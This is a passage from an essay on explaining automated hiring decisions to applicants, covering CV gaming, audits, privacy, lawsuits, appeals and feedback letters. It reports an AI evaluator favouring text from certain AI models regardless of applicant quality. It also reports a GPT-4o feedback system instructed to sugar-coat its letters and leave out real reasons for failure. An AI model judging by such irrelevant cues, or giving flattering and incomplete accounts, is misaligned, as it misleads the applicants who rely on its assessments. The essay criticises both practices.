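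The case for precise explanations is that secrecy hasn't stopped applicants from tailoring their CVs to AI. Jones (2026), in *Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests*, reports research by the job site CV-Library, which found people changing their CVs because they expect AI to read them. The site worries that this makes it harder for anyone to stand out. Secrecy can also reward the wrong things. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports that this preference has nothing to do with the applicant's quality, so an applicant may gain more by switching chatbots than by learning a job skill such as payroll. Applicants who know the real criteria can at least spend their effort on those.

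Employers can reduce the risk of applicants gaming the scores by scoring things they can check, such as a certificate with a number and an issuing body, rather than claims like "strong communicator." They can also leave the point values out of the advertisement and give them only in the decision letter, though anyone who applies again will already know them.

Letting applicants edit the record creates a similar opening, which the background-check company Justifacts partly addresses. Its software fills in an applicant's details from her resume and highlights any changes she makes, so the employer can compare the two versions. This could backfire for Ana, because a recruiter who sees that she added three years may suspect her of padding. The employer should check each change against the original resume. Ana's dates are on her original resume, so the employer can accept them at once. If Ben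 adds a certificate that isn't on his resume, the employer can ask him for a copy.

Tools that write resumes could help too. The one in *Career-Aware Resume Tailoring* records the source of each statement and writes only what the applicant can support. It currently doesn't share this record, so an employer can't tell its resumes from those of a tool that makes things up.

### Other applicants' privacy, and the fear of lawsuits

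Four of the 20 job seekers in Bhattacharya and Verbert's study wanted to see the skills, experience or previous employers of people who had landed similar jobs. The request is sensible because applicants can't judge the competition from their own records alone. But the successful applicants never agreed to serve as examples, and in a small town, a description like "a certified payroll officer with 12 years at the hospital" may identify someone even without a name.

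Ana's breakdown avoids the problem because it contains only her own data. An employer that ranks applicants instead of using a cut-off could also tell her the lowest score among the applicants it invited to interview. This reveals little about anyone if it invited ten people, but if it invited only one, it discloses that person's score. Checking that the employer applied the same rule to everyone requires other applicants' records, which an auditor bound by confidentiality can examine.

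Employers also fear that a written reason will end up in court. *Zara* (Yazdani, Mahajan and Ansari, 2025) lists this fear among the causes of poor feedback, along with the number of applicants and recruiters' lack of time. The fear has some basis, because a letter commits the employer to an account of its decision that it might later contradict, a risk it avoids by giving no reason. A lawyer who obtained Todd Baker's assessment and Tamika Williams's would find them very useful.

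A rejection letter that lists recorded facts and points leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "not the right fit", which an applicant can read as a polite way of rejecting her for her age or accent. No one knows whether giving reasons leads to more lawsuits or fewer, and employers will probably follow their lawyers' advice until someone counts them.

The conflict is sharper with the per-decision audit tool, which is meant to let an employer tell an applicant that her protected characteristics lowered her score by a stated number of points and that she would otherwise have advanced. A lawyer would almost certainly stop an employer from sending that message, and an employer that knew this should reverse the decision. Using the tool before the rejection becomes final would be better for both applicants and employers.

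### Thousands of rejections

Human review takes less time than employers' complaints suggest, at least for ordinary jobs. Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026) cites a Workday report that found a median of 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier. At a minute each, a recruiter could read every resume for such a job in a little over an hour. The workload is a much stronger argument against human review for popular jobs at large companies, where reading ten thousand applications would take one person a month of full-time work.

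At that scale, handling appeals takes less time than reading every resume, because few people appeal. The recruitment company micro1, which built Zara, offers feedback to people who fail its AI interviews. Over three days, 4,820 people failed and 10.7% asked for feedback. If 10.7% of the 290 people Ana's employer rejected appealed, it would have 31 appeals. At five minutes each, they would take about two and a half hours, half as long as reading all 300 resumes. The share who appeal may be higher, though, because an appeal could get them an interview.

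Software can also settle the easy cases. If Ana points to dates that are plainly on her resume, the employer can correct the record and score it again without a reviewer. Reviewers would then see only disputes about what counts as payroll experience. Allowing ten days for replies delays the interviews, but filling a post takes around 60 days, according to the same Workday report. The less work an appeal takes, however, the more the process depends on applicants noticing errors, so the employer should also have someone read a random sample of the rejections that nobody contests.

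### Letters from a language model

Writing thousands of individual letters by hand would cost more than answering the appeals, so employers will be tempted to use a language model. Zara already does this for interviews, giving applicants far more feedback than most get elsewhere. GPT-4o reads the interview report, picks out two or three strengths and two or three weaknesses, and writes advice on each. One front-end developer, for example, learned that their explanations of several technical topics could have been clearer. Rejected applicants can interview again immediately for other skills, or after 30 days for the same skills.

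But the published instructions rule out some honest answers. They tell the model to be "sugar-coated", to avoid feedback on soft skills and communication, and never to assume that the applicant lacks experience. Yet the interview assesses interpersonal skills as well as technical ones. Someone who failed because of poor communication or inexperience would receive a kind letter about something else, and might spend the 30 days working on that instead. Yazdani and colleagues left out soft skills to make the feedback less subjective. That aim is reasonable, but the employer could achieve it more honestly by not scoring soft skills.

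Some job seekers also want blunter feedback. One told Bhattacharya and Verbert that ChatGPT had been too positive about a resume and needed to be critical sometimes. Of the 13 participants who liked having advice from both a simulated mentor and a stricter simulated recruiter, nine found the recruiter's more useful. These people were preparing an application, and might have wanted gentler feedback just after a rejection.

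Ana's employer can produce its letters without a language model. At almost no cost, its software can fill a template with the recorded facts, the points and the lines they came from, and the letter will match the score because both use the same numbers. If the employer wants warmer wording, a model can rewrite the letter, as long as the software then checks that every figure and quoted line is still there. An employer that lets a language model score whole resumes doesn't have these numbers to put in a template. It can ask the model for reasons and test a sample of them by altering resumes, but it can't guarantee that any particular applicant's letter is true.
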